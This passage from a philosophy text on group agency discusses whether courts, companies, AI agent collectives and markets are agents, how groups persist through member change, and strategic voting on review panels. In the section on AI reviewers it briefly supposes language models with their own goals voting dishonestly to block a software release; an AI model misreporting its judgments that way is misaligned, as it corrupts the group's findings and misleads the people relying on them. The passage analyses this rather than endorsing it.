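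One could object that developers chose the business and told the agents to stay solvent. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, argue that ordinary systems of several software agents are not agents at any level, because people set their boundaries and goals from outside. They allow that engineers might one day create the conditions for a real agent to emerge from such a system, but thought nobody had yet done so. The self-funding company comes closer to being a real agent than the systems they had in mind. Barandiaran and his colleagues accept that an agent may owe its origins to others, and the company would need to stay solvent even if its developers had never mentioned money.

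The way the company stays solvent might still disqualify it. *Defining Agency* excludes regulation by a part that applies a fixed rule regardless of the state of the other parts. The fourth agent would be such a part if it simply moved to the cheapest host whenever the balance dropped below 200 dollars. The company would satisfy the definition only if a shortage changed how the whole company worked, for example by leading the first agent to seek better-paid jobs and the second to use a cheaper model for easy texts.

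Even then, Stapleton and Froese would not speak of collective agency. They reserve that term for agents whose members are also agents, and call an agent whose members are not agents a "multi-system agent". For someone asking whether the company itself is an agent, this is only a difference of vocabulary.

### Life or agency?

Like the translation business with an operator, a court depends on outside funds. The state pays the judges, appoints new ones when they retire, and could abolish the court. If dependence on outside funds prevents a collective from being an agent, then courts, which are among the usual examples of group agents, are not agents.

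An enactivist could reply that a court sustains itself in other ways. The clerks prepare cases for the judges, and the judgments give lawyers a reason to bring more cases. But the four AI agents could also sustain one another without paying their own running costs, perhaps by repairing each other's files after a crash. So money can't decide whether a group sustains itself. If the agents could never recover from a failure without the operator, that would be better evidence that they don't sustain themselves.

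The critic can go further and say that self-maintenance is a mark of life and has nothing to do with agency. Agents often pursue goals that don't help them survive. A committee may organize a town's centenary and then dissolve as planned. A hunger striker risks her life for a cause. Barandiaran and his colleagues can account for the hunger striker, because they allow that an agent may maintain its habits or the coherence of its behaviour. She could be preserving her identity as a protester while her body weakens. But this answer makes the condition much easier to meet. A panel that keeps revising its verdicts to make them consistent is also maintaining the coherence of its behaviour, regardless of who funds the panel.

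Enactivists can still argue that without self-maintenance, an observer has to draw the agent's boundary, which starts a regress because the observer needs a boundary too. But the regress ends at any observer who has a boundary of her own, as human beings do. The argument therefore shows only that not every agent can get its boundary from another agent. Some agents still might, including companies, whose founders and lawyers decide what belongs to them.

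Even if an agent must maintain itself, what counts as an agent still depends on the observer. Tomczyk reports a reply by Fred Cummins about the kitten example in the table. The kitten is not acting when its mother pulls it close, because the movement comes from outside it. But if we treat the mother and her kittens as one system, the movement comes from within, and the family meets all three conditions. Tomczyk concludes that researchers with different aims may draw the boundaries of an agent differently.

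Businesses raise the same difficulty. Customers pay a firm for its work, and their payments fund that work, so the payments seem to be part of the loop. Lewis-Martin nonetheless excludes customers from the business, while counting students as parts of a university. Both judgments are sensible, but operational closure doesn't explain the difference, because students also help fund the teaching.

John Mingers, another critic whom Tomczyk discusses, doubts that groups can be self-producing. A cell makes its own parts, but a company doesn't make its employees, who can leave and may belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by treating a social system as made up of communications, each of which produces others. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explained how the communications arise from what people do. Tomczyk accepts that groups can meet the three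 conditions without being alive, but thinks they can do so because they have living members.

A company of AI agents would have no living members, but it could start new copies of its translator when business was good, and so make its own members as no human company can. Mingers's objection would then be much weaker. Tomczyk's point about living members would remain, and somebody who thinks that only living things can give a group values of its own will still deny that the company has any. But on the functional account the source of a goal doesn't matter, so both versions of the translation business could have goals if they reliably adjusted what they did to achieve them. Self-maintenance could then give a collective goals that nobody gave it, but goals that came from an operator's instructions could be real too.

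## Does a group agent survive when its members change?

A company of AI agents that copies its members may one day consist entirely of copies. Whether it would still be the same company depends on what makes any group the same group over time. This is a question about numerical identity, which means being one and the same thing. Resemblance is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, since a firm may remain the same firm after changing a great deal, and two new branches of a bank may be exactly alike.

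A court can survive an exchange of members, unlike French's aggregates. Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, gives the example of the United States Supreme Court, where Amy Coney Barrett succeeded Ruth Bader Ginsburg. If that appointment had created a new court, the new court would have had no earlier decisions of its own to overrule.

List and Pettit hold that a group agent must be able to survive changes in its membership. *Collectivities without Intention* gives such survival as one of three reasons for social scientists to recognize a collectivity. The others are that it does something distinct from what its members do, and that we have to mention it to capture the significance of some of their acts. Survival also matters in practice, according to Lasagni, because whether today's group is responsible for a past act depends partly on whether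 it is the same group that acted.

### What could make it the same group?

In *The Identity of Social Groups*, Fine (2020) argues that groups are the same general kind of thing as material objects. Strohmaier explains Fine's theory with a car. At any moment the car consists of particular parts in a particular arrangement, but the parts can change over time, so the car still exists after a garage changes its wheels. Likewise, a reading group made up of Rory, Paris and Doyle can go on when Marty joins. The theory explains how a group can change members, but we still need a principle for deciding which later people belong to the same group, and four such principles have been influential.

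#### Structure and roles

To explain how a group survives a change of members, French pointed to a company's policies and procedures, and Tuomela to positions that successive people fill. Tuomela thinks that if Jean joins John and Jane in painting the house and John then leaves, the group of painters still exists, because Jean and Jane are pursuing its aim. In *Group beliefs* (1992), he holds that when members or their representatives accept a view while acting in their positions, they commit all the members to keep accepting it. A new judge on a court would then take on commitments that she had no part in making.

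Lasagni defends a version of this answer in which a group may survive some changes to its members or structure but not others. The band Florence and the Machine has changed its musicians, but it would probably not have survived the loss of its singer, Florence Welch, because its structure reserves a place for her in particular. Structures can change too, within limits set by whatever they rest on, such as a charter, a contract or a habit. A committee whose charter allows both majority voting and unanimity can switch from one to the other and remain the same committee. Lasagni concludes that if the charter forbids unanimity, a committee that switches to it is no longer the same committee.

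That conclusion is hard to accept. Lasagni expects the switch to attract sanctions, but if the old committee ceased to exist when it broke its charter, there is nobody left to punish. It seems better to say that the same committee has broken its rules. Lasagni also leaves open what happens when the foundations change, as when Italy amended three articles of its constitution to cut its parliament from 945 members to 600.

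#### Attitudes that develop in an orderly way

List and Pettit identify a group agent over time by how its beliefs and desires evolve. Suppose the editorial board of a philosophy journal rejects all papers over 8,000 words, notices that it is losing good historical work, and raises the limit. Its new policy follows from its old one together with new evidence. If nine strangers took over the journal and set a limit without looking at what the board had thought, their policy would not develop from the board's earlier views.

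Lewis-Martin objects that we can't trace how a system's beliefs evolve until we know which system we are tracing. If two boards adopted the same policies in the same order, we couldn't tell from the sequence alone which policy belonged to which board. List and Pettit could reply that each board's later views depend on its own earlier ones. But to trace that dependence, we would have to look at how the boards are organized, including who reads whose minutes.

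#### A continuing commitment

Rovane holds that a group agent lasts as long as there is a commitment to rational unity for the sake of some project. She thinks an agent consists only of thoughts and actions related in the right way. The philosophy department described earlier could therefore replace every professor and survive, provided that the newcomers took up the department's reasons and went on working out what its doctorate should require. It could also cease to be an agent without losing anyone, if the professors stopped working this out and merely voted.

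#### A process that keeps itself going

Enactivists compare groups with organisms. Jonas observed that an animal can't be identical with its matter, since it has to keep replacing that matter to stay alive. In Lewis-Martin's account, a group likewise lasts as long as its processes continue to sustain one another. This may require the group to change, and he contrasts Netflix with the video-rental chain Blockbuster, which failed to adapt.

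### Replacement, division and merger

If the journal's board replaces one of its nine original editors each year, none of them will remain after nine years. Under all four answers, it can still be the same board if the newcomers fill the same posts, build on the existing policies, care about the project and keep the papers coming in.

Pfeiffer doubts that there is always a fact about whether a group agent has survived. A retired employee of Gulf Oil who is proud of its recent record may call it the same company, while one who feels innocent of its recent crimes may call it a different one. Pfeiffer concludes that identity depends partly on our purposes, such as taxing the company or collecting its debts. People do choose their words to suit their purposes, but a retiree who deplores what Gulf Oil has become seems to assume that it is still the same company. A retiree who says "It isn't the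 same company" may only mean that it has changed for the worse.

The answers differ when a group's members are replaced suddenly. Suppose all nine editors of a journal resign on Monday in a dispute over its price, and the publisher replaces them by Friday.

When nine editors of a journal are replaced, the board survives if having the same posts and rules makes it the same board. For List and Pettit, it survives only if the new editors treat the old policies as their starting point, perhaps after reading the minutes. Rovane would ask whether anyone has taken up the reasoning the nine left unfinished. An enactivist would look at whether authors, referees and editors are still keeping the journal going, since even a full board will not last long if nobody submits papers.

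If the nine start a rival journal and keep arguing about the same papers, two boards can claim to be the old one. The publisher's board has the posts, the title and the archive, while the rebels' board has the old commitment and most of the old opinions. Both may qualify if the test is whether a board's attitudes are orderly. But the old board can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and they are separate boards competing for the same authors.

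One could say that the old board ended when it split, or that it continues as whichever board kept the title. Another option, proposed by Wilhelm and described by Lasagni, is to treat groups as series of momentary stages. An earlier stage can then be linked with two later ones without being the same thing as either. An author whose paper the old board had accepted but not yet printed needs to know which journal will print it, and the two boards could agree on that without deciding which of them is the old one.

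Mergers raise the same difficulty in reverse. Suppose journal A hides authors' names from referees and journal B does not. If B's editors join A's board and follow A's rules, the structural answer implies that only A's board survives. If the two boards draw up a new charter together, it is more natural to say that a new board has replaced both. The merged board also inherits contradictory views on anonymous review and must give up one of them to have a consistent policy.

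Rovane can explain mergers and divisions most easily because she doesn't assume that agents come in fixed sizes. On her view, the editors would form one larger agent if they pooled their reasons, and it would divide into smaller ones if they stopped. On the enactive view, the two offices are still two groups, despite sharing a name, if they keep separate budgets and referees and neither would suffer if the other closed.

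### An orchestrator whose parts are all replaced

The members of a group of AI systems can change in a single night. Suppose a publisher asks an orchestrator to revise a drug handbook. The orchestrator writes a task file containing the aims, the rules and a promise to deliver chapter 7 on Thursday. On Monday it starts twenty subagents, one for each chapter, and each stops running after it sends in its report.

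The subagent for chapter 7 reports that a dosage table from 1998 lists adult doses for children. The orchestrator decides to leave the table out and records the decision in its memory store. By evening, the text the orchestrator has to read has grown too long, so the surrounding program has it write a summary and continue from that. The summary omits what was wrong with the table. Overnight, the supplier of the underlying model replaces it with a new one. On Tuesday, the new model reads the summary, the task file and the memory store, and continues the work.

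To compare the answers, we have to distinguish members from parts and tools. Lasagni points out that a judge is a member of the Supreme Court but her arm is not, so being part of a member doesn't make something a member of the group. Here, a member is something that fills a role in the group, a part is anything else that helps make up the group, and a tool is something outside the group that the group uses.

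| What makes it the same group | Subagents | Underlying model | Task file and memory store | Same group on Tuesday? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and roles | Members, each filling a post briefly | Fills the orchestrator's post, as its predecessor did | The task file serves as a charter and the store is a tool | Yes, unless the post was reserved for the old model |
| Orderly attitudes | Members if their judgments help form the group's views, otherwise tools | Part that updates the group's views | Parts, if the system relies on them and corrects them | Yes, if Tuesday's views build on Monday's |
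| Commitment to a project | Not parts themselves, though their thoughts about the project may be | Like the subagents, a place where thinking happens | Records of earlier thinking | Only if the new model takes up the project and its reasons |
| Self-sustaining process | Parts, if their work helps keep the rest going | Part on the same condition | Parts on the same condition | There was probably no such group on Monday either |

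On the structural answer, the night's events resemble a change of chief executive. But as with Lasagni's singer, if the publisher had approved only the old model for medical work and reserved the post for it, the replacement would end the group, however well the new model did the job.

On List and Pettit's answer, the compressed summary may matter more than the new model. Suppose a corrected table arrives on Tuesday. A system with a record of the original error could determine that the objection no longer applied. The new model has only the instruction to leave the table out, so it will either exclude a good table or include it with no basis for judging whether that is safe. Losing one reason doesn't end an agent, since people forget their reasons too. But if every summary kept the decisions without the reasons, the group's views would soon stop responding to evidence in an orderly way.

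An enactivist would object that the model's supplier made the replacement and the publisher pays for everything, whereas an animal replaces its own cells. If the orchestrator had chosen and installed the new model because the old one was failing, and had paid for it by selling handbooks, the same change could have been part of the group maintaining itself.

The structural and attitude answers can both count Tuesday's system as the same group agent as Monday's, but they can differ if a technician deletes the memory store and the summary, leaving the old model and the task file in place. On the structural answer, the group survives, like a court whose archive has burned down. On List and Pettit's attitude answer, it may not, because it has lost its beliefs about the twenty chapters and has to form new ones. Rovane could say that the project remains but that the system can't continue Monday's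 reasoning on Tuesday. On the attitude answer, keeping the same model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the group to survive, although engineers might naturally think of the model as the agent.

Software is also much easier to divide than an editorial board. Anyone can copy the task file and the memory store into a second folder and start another orchestrator from them. Both groups will begin with the same beliefs and the same promise about chapter 7. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) emphasizes that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and swarm, and that what looks like one agent is often many instances of several models.

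One legal response is to identify AI agents by what they own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) proposes an "A-corp", a registered entity that people own and AI systems run. AI agents need computing power whatever their goals, so they would hold it through an A-corp, whose assets can be legally confiscated. If both orchestrators acted for one A-corp, the publisher would know whom to sue over chapter 7. But the proposal lets arbitrary collections of AI systems act through an A-corp, so the same A-corp could stay registered even if one agent behind it were replaced by another, or if there were no group agent behind it at all.

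### Is the memory store more than a record?

One might object that nothing on the publisher's servers believed anything during the night. A diary that lists all of a dead woman's opinions is only a record of what she once believed, and a stored file seems no different.

A sleeping person still has beliefs because of what she would do if she woke. Likewise, the publisher's system will read its stored records in the morning and act on them if someone or something restarts it. To test whether the records guide its decisions, an experimenter could alter one overnight and see whether the next day's decisions change to match. It would also matter whether the system corrects the altered record when evidence contradicts it.

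This test is not enough, because a stranger can learn from a diary too. If a competing publisher found the memory store, its own orchestrator might also avoid the 1998 table. But the competitor would treat the promise about chapter 7 as a fact about somebody else's plans, while the successor treats it as its own if it delivers the chapter on Thursday or warns the publisher that it will be late. Tuomela's account supports this distinction, since a group's belief commits its members to keep accepting it and doesn't just inform them of what others once accepted. If no successor ever starts, the objection is right and only a record remains.

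### Can a group agent be short-lived?

A group might be an agent for only an afternoon, just as a mayfly is an agent despite its very short adult life. A jury hears one case, forms a view of the facts, acts on it by returning a verdict, and dissolves. None of List's conditions for an intentional agent requires a group to replace its members. An agent has to last long enough to form a view and act on it, and somewhat longer to show that it can revise that view, but the twelve original jurors could do all of this.

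Lasagni's account implies that a group agent need not even be able to survive the replacement of a member. If a band can have a structure that reserves every place for a particular person, so can a group agent. Two partners might run a firm under an agreement that dissolves it when either leaves. Until then, the firm could keep consistent accounts, revise its plans and honour its contracts as well as any other. Surviving changes of membership is not sufficient for group agency either, as the bakery queue showed.

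It is therefore better to treat persistence as evidence. If a court keeps developing the same line of decisions as its judges change, the pattern probably depends on how the court works and not just on who sits there. The evidence is weaker when one copy of a model replaces another, because twenty copies may behave alike as a result of their shared training, however the group is organized. A replacement with a different design is a better test. Srinivasan (2026) notes that the specialized agents to which a primary agent delegates often come from different companies. If the publisher replaced several of its subagents with other companies' models and the handbook's policies still developed as before, it would be harder to attribute the result to the members alone.

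## Do group agents exist, or only their members?

A court's line of decisions may continue after all the judges who began it are gone, but judges wrote every decision. Someone who concludes that the court itself is not an agent could be making any of three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Methodological individualism is the claim that we should explain social phenomena by individuals' attitudes, actions and relations. Max Weber wanted sociologists to treat states and companies as the outcome of what particular people do, because only people act in ways we can understand. Karl Popper took a similar position. J. W. N. Watkins allowed that full employment might explain inflation, but he called this a half-way explanation, since a full one would trace inflation to people's beliefs and circumstances. Jon Elster asked for the mechanism by which individual choices produce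 a social result. None of this rules out group agents. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel 2026) notes that List and Pettit consider their view compatible with individualism, because they hold that a group contains nothing except its members and the way they are organized.

A stronger claim is that sentences like "the court believes the statute is valid" are never literally true. A third is that such sentences may be true, but appealing to group agents explains nothing more once we have described the members.

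Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects both the claim that groups are not literally agents and the claim that group agents explain nothing. He distinguishes two versions of the first claim: that ascribing agency to a group is a metaphor, and that the agency belongs to one or more individuals but we credit it to the group for convenience. The second claim would make group agents what he calls theoretical fictions.

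### Many agents of one event

Groups often do things that none of their members could do alone, and it is tempting to infer that something besides the members must be doing them. Ludwig (2015), in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, argues that this inference is invalid. He starts with the sentence "We lifted a piano", which has two readings:

- Separately: for each of us, there is an event in which a piano goes up, and that person is an agent of it.
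- Together: there is an event in which a piano goes up, and each of us is an agent of it.

The readings differ only in the order of "each" and "there is". If four people lift the piano together, one event has four agents, and the sentence can be true without a fifth. Likewise, "We solved the crossword" is true if each of us intentionally contributed to the solution, even if nobody could have finished the puzzle alone.

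Ludwig's main opponents are Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, who argued in 2010 that some groups have cognitive abilities of their own. In one experiment they discuss, 106 people played a number game in 18 online groups. A computer picked a number between 51 and 100, and each player entered a number from 0 to 50, trying to make the group's total match. After each round the players saw what the others had entered and whether the total was too high or too low. Over time, some players came to react strongly to this feedback while others hardly changed their numbers. Groups whose players differed more in this way improved more. Theiner and his colleagues describe this as the group organizing itself. Ludwig thinks that only the individual players learned, each finding out how to contribute better given what the others were doing.

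Ludwig's opponents also hold that a process that would count as thinking in somebody's head counts as thinking when a group carries it out. They apply this to a task in which each person in a network tries to choose a colour different from their neighbours' colours. Someone solving the puzzle alone would have to plan and backtrack. Ludwig replies that the argument depends on what "the same process" means. If it means the same inputs and outputs, the principle makes inner workings irrelevant, which he regards as the mistake of behaviourism. If it means the same steps, the group doesn't take them. A single solver looking at a ring with an even number of places sees that two alternating colours will work, whereas each person in the group watches a few neighbours and switches colour when there is a clash. Imagining the group's steps inside a head doesn't help to answer the disputed question of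 whether they amount to thinking.

Interpretivists can accept most of this. They judge a system by its conduct across many situations, so they wouldn't count it as an agent just because it solved one puzzle.

Another of Ludwig's examples shows only that a joint achievement isn't sufficient for group agency. It leaves open whether successive members can ever make up a group agent. In the example, one person works on a problem for a lifetime, a successor takes it further, and a third finishes it. Because the three were never alive together, Ludwig thinks nobody could call their work a group-level cognitive process. The judges who develop a court's doctrine over two centuries are never all alive together either, but unlike the researchers, they have rules that bind each of them to what the earlier ones decided.

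Ludwig grants that a system of many thinkers could in principle be a thinker itself, so he does not claim that group agents are impossible. He mostly sets aside List and Pettit's argument from voting. He has removed a bad reason for believing in group agents, but someone who wants to deny that courts and companies are agents needs a further argument.

### Spiegel's synchronized individuals

Spiegel thinks that what people call a group agent is only a number of individuals who have synchronized their intentions. She bases this on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's account of how human cooperation evolved.

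In Tomasello's account, early humans first learned to pursue a shared goal with partners they knew personally. When they hunted an antelope together, each had a role and knew the other's. Chimpanzees that hunt monkeys also coordinate their movements, but afterwards each tries to grab the whole catch, so Tomasello thinks they never had a shared goal. About 150,000 years ago, when human groups had grown too large for everyone to know everyone, people began to coordinate through conventions that all members of a culture learned. Spiegel points out that this account involves only individuals and their abilities. She describes the result as a function from individual intentions to a synchronized one. For example, if some hunters want hares and others antelopes, and they can't hunt both, they might decide by majority.

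She requires members to be unanimous only in wishing to belong to the group, and this wish may be implicit. This requirement fits a hunting party better than a factory. Pettit's unwilling employee, who would starve without her job, wants her wage but may have no wish to belong to the company. If turning up for work is enough to show an implicit wish, the requirement excludes hardly anyone.

Spiegel grants that describing a group as an agent is often shorter than describing its members, but she denies that this is evidence that group agents exist. She compares such descriptions to the gas laws, which are much simpler than a description of every particle even though physicists can derive them from statistical mechanics. The comparison helps her opponents at least as much, because physicists who explained temperature by the motion of particles concluded that they had found what temperature consists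 in, not that gases have no temperature.

Spiegel also considers the fine of about five billion dollars that an American regulator imposed on Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. List and Pettit would say that the company can be responsible in addition to the people who made the decisions. Spiegel replies that the punishment always falls on individuals, perhaps on an employee who knew nothing and lost her job when profits dropped. This is a serious objection to the fine, but it doesn't show that Facebook isn't an agent, because a punishment can be unfair to bystanders whether or not the offender is an agent.

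### Why Pettit thinks group beliefs are not a metaphor

Some people regard group beliefs as a metaphor, as when a poet calls the sea angry. Pettit replies that, unlike the poet's description, ascribing a belief to a group implies something about how its parts are organized. The claim that a company believes its stock is low is true only if its staff are organized to keep that view up to date and act on it.

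In some groups, the agency does belong to certain individuals. If a dictator forms all of a group's views, Pettit and his critics can agree that the group has no agency beyond the dictator's. But groups can hold views that none of their members hold. The following case adapts one that Moen takes from Franz Dietrich and Christian List. A city lets its engineers decide whether a bridge is cracked and its lawyers decide whether a crack would oblige the city to close it.

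| | The bridge is cracked | If it is cracked, the city must close it | The city must close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | yes | no | no |
| Lawyers | no | yes | no |
| City | yes | yes | yes |

Each department's view is consistent, and both departments think the bridge can stay open. But the city relies on the engineers about the crack and on the lawyers about the law, so it concludes that it must close the bridge.

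Moen sees this as a problem for group agency. He thinks an observer would expect a group to reject a claim that its well-informed members unanimously reject, so the city's conclusion would be unintelligible without looking at the departments. But neither department is well informed about both premises. An observer who knows the city's two findings would expect this conclusion, and it is better supported than what either department believes. Moen could still correctly say that someone who knew the departments' views and the city's rule would also have predicted it.

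### Supervenience

List and Pettit accept that a group's attitudes and actions supervene on its members' contributions, which means that the attitudes and actions can't differ unless the contributions differ too. If the members of two groups contribute in exactly the same way, including in how they apply the rules, the groups can't have different beliefs.

A group's view on a question need not depend only on its members' views on that question. On the panel of software reviewers described earlier, A favours release, B opposes it because of the licence, and C opposes it because of the tests. Under premise-based voting, the panel releases the update. If C instead agreed with B that the tests pass and the licence is unclear, A would still favour release and B and C would still oppose it. But the licence would now fail by two votes to one, so the panel would hold the update back.

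The two panels have the same opinions about release, member by member, but reach opposite decisions. Only the members' judgments on the other questions explain the difference, which is why List and Pettit call the group's dependence on its members holistic. This kind of dependence also explains how a group can be autonomous in their sense without any force acting on it from outside its members.

Spiegel objects that supervenience merely redescribes the step from votes to verdicts. When majority voting produces contradictions, she would rather say that the attempt to form a group has failed, or relax the conditions until the members can accept a result. She is right that supervenience doesn't prove that group agents exist, since the length of a queue supervenes on where people stand and a queue is not an agent. But premise-based voting already relaxes the conditions, because it doesn't treat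 every question alike. She largely agrees with List and Pettit on the mathematics, but disagrees with them about whether the output is a belief.

### A committee that votes strategically

The argument that group agents explain nothing extra is most persuasive when members vote dishonestly. Moen's example of a party that denies global warming is less troubling than it first appears, because its dissenting members don't need to lie. Two of the three members reject the premise that warming would oblige the party to support emissions cuts, so the party wouldn't support them even if everyone voted truthfully. Moen suggests that the two might lie anyway, in case somebody changes sides.

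The software panel is a harder case for defenders of group agents because a lie can change the outcome there. Suppose people sit on the panel, and B and C know each other's opinions. The panel will release the update unless B votes that the tests fail or C votes that the licence is unclear.

Suppose B and C each gain 1 if the update is held back and lose 0.2 in discomfort if they lie. If one lies, the other does best to vote honestly, so there are two equilibria in which only one of them lies. In a third equilibrium, each lies with probability 0.8. Voting honestly is then worth 0.8 on average, because that is the chance that the other will lie, and lying is worth the same, 1 − 0.2. Both vote honestly with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so in this equilibrium the panel releases the update only 4 per cent of the time.

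An observer who treated the panel as a rational agent with three well-informed advisers would nearly always predict its decision wrongly. The observer would expect the panel to find that both conditions hold, as most of the reviewers believe, and to release the update. Moen is right that we have to study the reviewers and their motives to understand how this panel forms its view.

Suppose only C lied, so the panel's recorded finding is that the licence is unclear. Programmers start replacing the borrowed code, and the legal department writes to its owner. Anyone who knows the finding can predict this, but someone who asked the reviewers for their honest opinions would predict wrongly, because A and C both believe the licence is clear.

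An individualist can correct the prediction by adding that the staff follow the panel's records. The members' motives will then refer to what the panel has found, but that alone doesn't show that the panel has a view. People can act on the supposed views of someone who doesn't exist, as when a child tidies her room because of what she believes Father Christmas thinks.

A better test comes a month later, when another update contains the same code and B and C want it released. If the panel sticks to its finding and refuses, the finding constrains the reviewers even though they would now prefer to drop it. The group-level description then predicts the refusal, which a list of the reviewers' beliefs and wishes about the new update would not. If C instead votes that the licence is clear, C used the finding only to justify what C wanted the first time, and the member-level description is the better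 one.

List and Pettit looked for rules that would give members no reason to lie. A rule does this if the group settles each question separately, using only the votes on that question, and if extra support for a claim never causes the group to reject it. But when the questions are connected, only unattractive procedures reliably achieve this, such as letting one member decide everything. The alternative is to change what members care about, so that B and C want to get the tests and the licence right rather than to decide the release. List and Pettit hope that people might come to care about this because they want the esteem of others, but admit it is hard to see how to bring this about. Moen concludes that group agency works only for idealized people, though he relies on a constructed example, which isn't evidence of how often real members lie.

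### Where individualism stops when the members are AI systems

Suppose three language models sit on the panel. An individualist who wants to explain why the panel refused to release an update has to decide which individuals to mention.

An individualist could say that only the models are agents, not the panel. The same account then applies as for human reviewers, provided that the models are agents, which the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, for example, denies. If the individualist counts them as agents because their behaviour is flexible and goal-directed, the panel might count as an agent by the same test. It may also be unclear how many individuals there are. If the firm runs one model with three different instructions, the panel could have three members or one.

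A follower of Weber would probably look for an explanation in the people who built and use the panel. Their beliefs and intentions explain why the panel exists, why it votes on premises and perhaps why its reviewers are cautious. But they don't explain why the panel found the licence unclear in this case, since the developers may never have seen this update and the manager who submitted it wanted it released.

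The remaining option is to describe the calculations inside the models. This may give the most complete explanation, but it is no longer individualism, because it leaves out the reviewers as well as the panel. A similar description of a human brain would leave out the person. Someone who thinks the panel doesn't exist because calculations explain everything it does would have to say the same about each model, and perhaps about herself.

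Ludwig's analysis also changes if the models have no intentions. If "the panel rejected the update" means that several agents intentionally contributed to one event, the sentence isn't true in the way that "we lifted the piano" is. It might still be true in another sense, perhaps as a report of what a machine did. Ludwig requires agents to have original intentionality, meaning that their states represent things without an outside observer assigning the meaning. A tree's rings don't meet this requirement, because they carry information about its age but can't misrepresent it. A critic could say that the models' states get their meaning only from the people who made and use them, and that combining such states in a panel adds none. This would exclude both the panel and the individual models as agents.

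Moen's objection is weaker the less agency the components have. Only something with goals of its own can vote strategically, so components without goals can't corrupt the group's beliefs in the way he describes. They may still make mistakes, and all three may make the same one, but these mistakes aren't evidence of smaller agents inside the panel. If the models have goals, the firm can try to follow List and Pettit's advice by instructing or training each reviewer to care only about answering its own question correctly. It would then have to check that the training had worked.

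Experiments could settle much of this. To estimate how often reviewers vote strategically, the firm could ask each one for a private judgment that has no effect on the release and compare it with their vote. It could also reverse one of the panel's recorded findings, or replace the reviewers but keep the records, and then measure whether the group-level or the member-level description predicts better.

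No experiment of this kind can show whether a pattern that the members completely determine is a further agent or only a useful way of describing them. Pettit and Spiegel could agree on every vote, record and prediction and still disagree about that. The firm can act before they agree. If the false finding about the licence came from C's wish to stop the release, the firm should change C's incentives or replace C. If honest reviewers keep producing decisions that most of them reject, it should examine the voting rule.

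## Why is a market usually not counted as an agent?

Pettit and Spiegel disagree about whether the panel of reviewers has a view of its own, but both can identify the rule that turns its members' votes into a verdict. A market has no such rule, and hardly anyone counts it as an agent. Yet markets respond to events all over the world, often before a committee could meet to discuss them.

### How news about tin travels

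Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, complained that economists treated the use of resources as a calculation from known facts, when nobody has all the facts. One person knows that a machine is standing idle, and another knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty. Such knowledge is often out of date before anyone can report it to a central office.

Hayek gives the example of tin. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery that has heard of neither event still has a reason to use less tin, perhaps by selling some of its soup in glass jars. Glass becomes more expensive too, so other users of glass look for a substitute. Tens of thousands of people may end up saving tin although nobody gave an order and very few know the cause. Hayek compares a producer in this system to an engineer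 who watches a few dials.

He also compares the price system with a mind. Even a planner who knew everything about a small economy couldn't rethink all its connections after each change. She would have to give every resource a number reflecting its importance to her plan, then use these numbers to adjust the plan. Prices play the same role among people who share no plan.

A market can look like a system that knows and decides. The price of tin rises when tin becomes scarcer, and people act on that price, so the price plays at least part of the role of a belief. Markets also have some of the flexibility that Pettit looks for in an agent, because when one supplier fails to deliver, another often steps in at once.

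### What is missing

The cannery wants to sell soup and the mine's owners want a profit, but neither has a goal for the market as a whole. Such separate goals can also explain behavior that might suggest the market has its own goal of matching supply with demand. Hayek notes that when quoted prices are rigid, much of the adjustment happens through other terms of the contract. If a city caps rents, for example, landlords may demand a fee for the keys. Each landlord wants more money, and some tenants would rather pay than go without a flat, which is enough to explain why the market seems to get around the cap. A company may also try to get around an obstacle, for example by seeking a partnership when a regulator blocks a takeover. But the manager who negotiates the partnership may have nothing personal to gain from it, and we explain what she does by what the company wants.

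A market also has no acts of its own. When people say "the market raised the price of tin", what happened is that many buyers and sellers agreed on higher prices. No rule makes those sales a decision by the tin market, in the way that a company's rules can make a show of hands the company's decision. Kirman (1992) points out in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that even the standard theory doesn't specify who changes prices if everyone in a competitive market takes them as given.

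A market also has nobody whose job is to notice and repair inconsistent demands. Traders do repair some inconsistencies for profit. If a tonne of tin costs 20,000 dollars in one port and 21,000 in another, and shipping costs 400, a trader can buy in the first port and sell in the second, which helps to close the gap. But buyers' combined choices can be inconsistent in a way that gives nobody a reason to correct them.

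### Two shoppers who are consistent only separately

Suppose Ann and Ben each have 12 dollars a week to spend on bread and wine. Ann buys six loaves first and spends the rest on wine. Ben buys six bottles first and spends the rest on bread. In week 1, a loaf costs 1 dollar and a bottle costs 2. In week 2, the prices are reversed.

| | Week 1 (bread 1, wine 2) | Week 2 (bread 2, wine 1) |
|---|---|---|
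| Ann | 6 loaves, 3 bottles | 6 loaves, 0 bottles |
| Ben | 0 loaves, 6 bottles | 3 loaves, 6 bottles |
| Total | 6 loaves, 9 bottles | 9 loaves, 6 bottles |

Economists check such choices against the weak axiom of revealed preference. A consumer breaks this axiom if she chooses basket X when she could afford Y, and at other prices chooses Y when she could afford X. Ann doesn't break it. She could have afforded her week 2 basket in week 1, but in week 2 her week 1 basket would have cost 15 dollars, and she had only 12. Ben doesn't break it either, because his week 2 basket would have cost 15 dollars in week 1, more than he had.

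We can treat the totals as the choices of one shopper with 24 dollars to spend each week. In week 1 she bought 6 loaves and 9 bottles, although 9 loaves and 6 bottles would have cost only 21 dollars. In week 2 she bought 9 loaves and 6 bottles, although her week 1 basket would have cost only 21 dollars. She chose each basket over the other, so she can't have had a settled preference between them.

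When the software reviewers' majority verdicts contradicted one another, the panel had to revise a verdict or leave the programmers without guidance. Ann and Ben don't have to revise anything. Neither has made a mistake, they may never have met, and the shop can serve them both.

### Almost any total is possible

In the 1970s, the economists Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how little we can infer about total demand from the rationality of each consumer. Kirman explains their results for an economy in which people only exchange goods they already own. Let p be the list of prices, Dᵢ(p) the goods that person i wants to have at those prices, and eᵢ the goods she starts with. Total excess demand is

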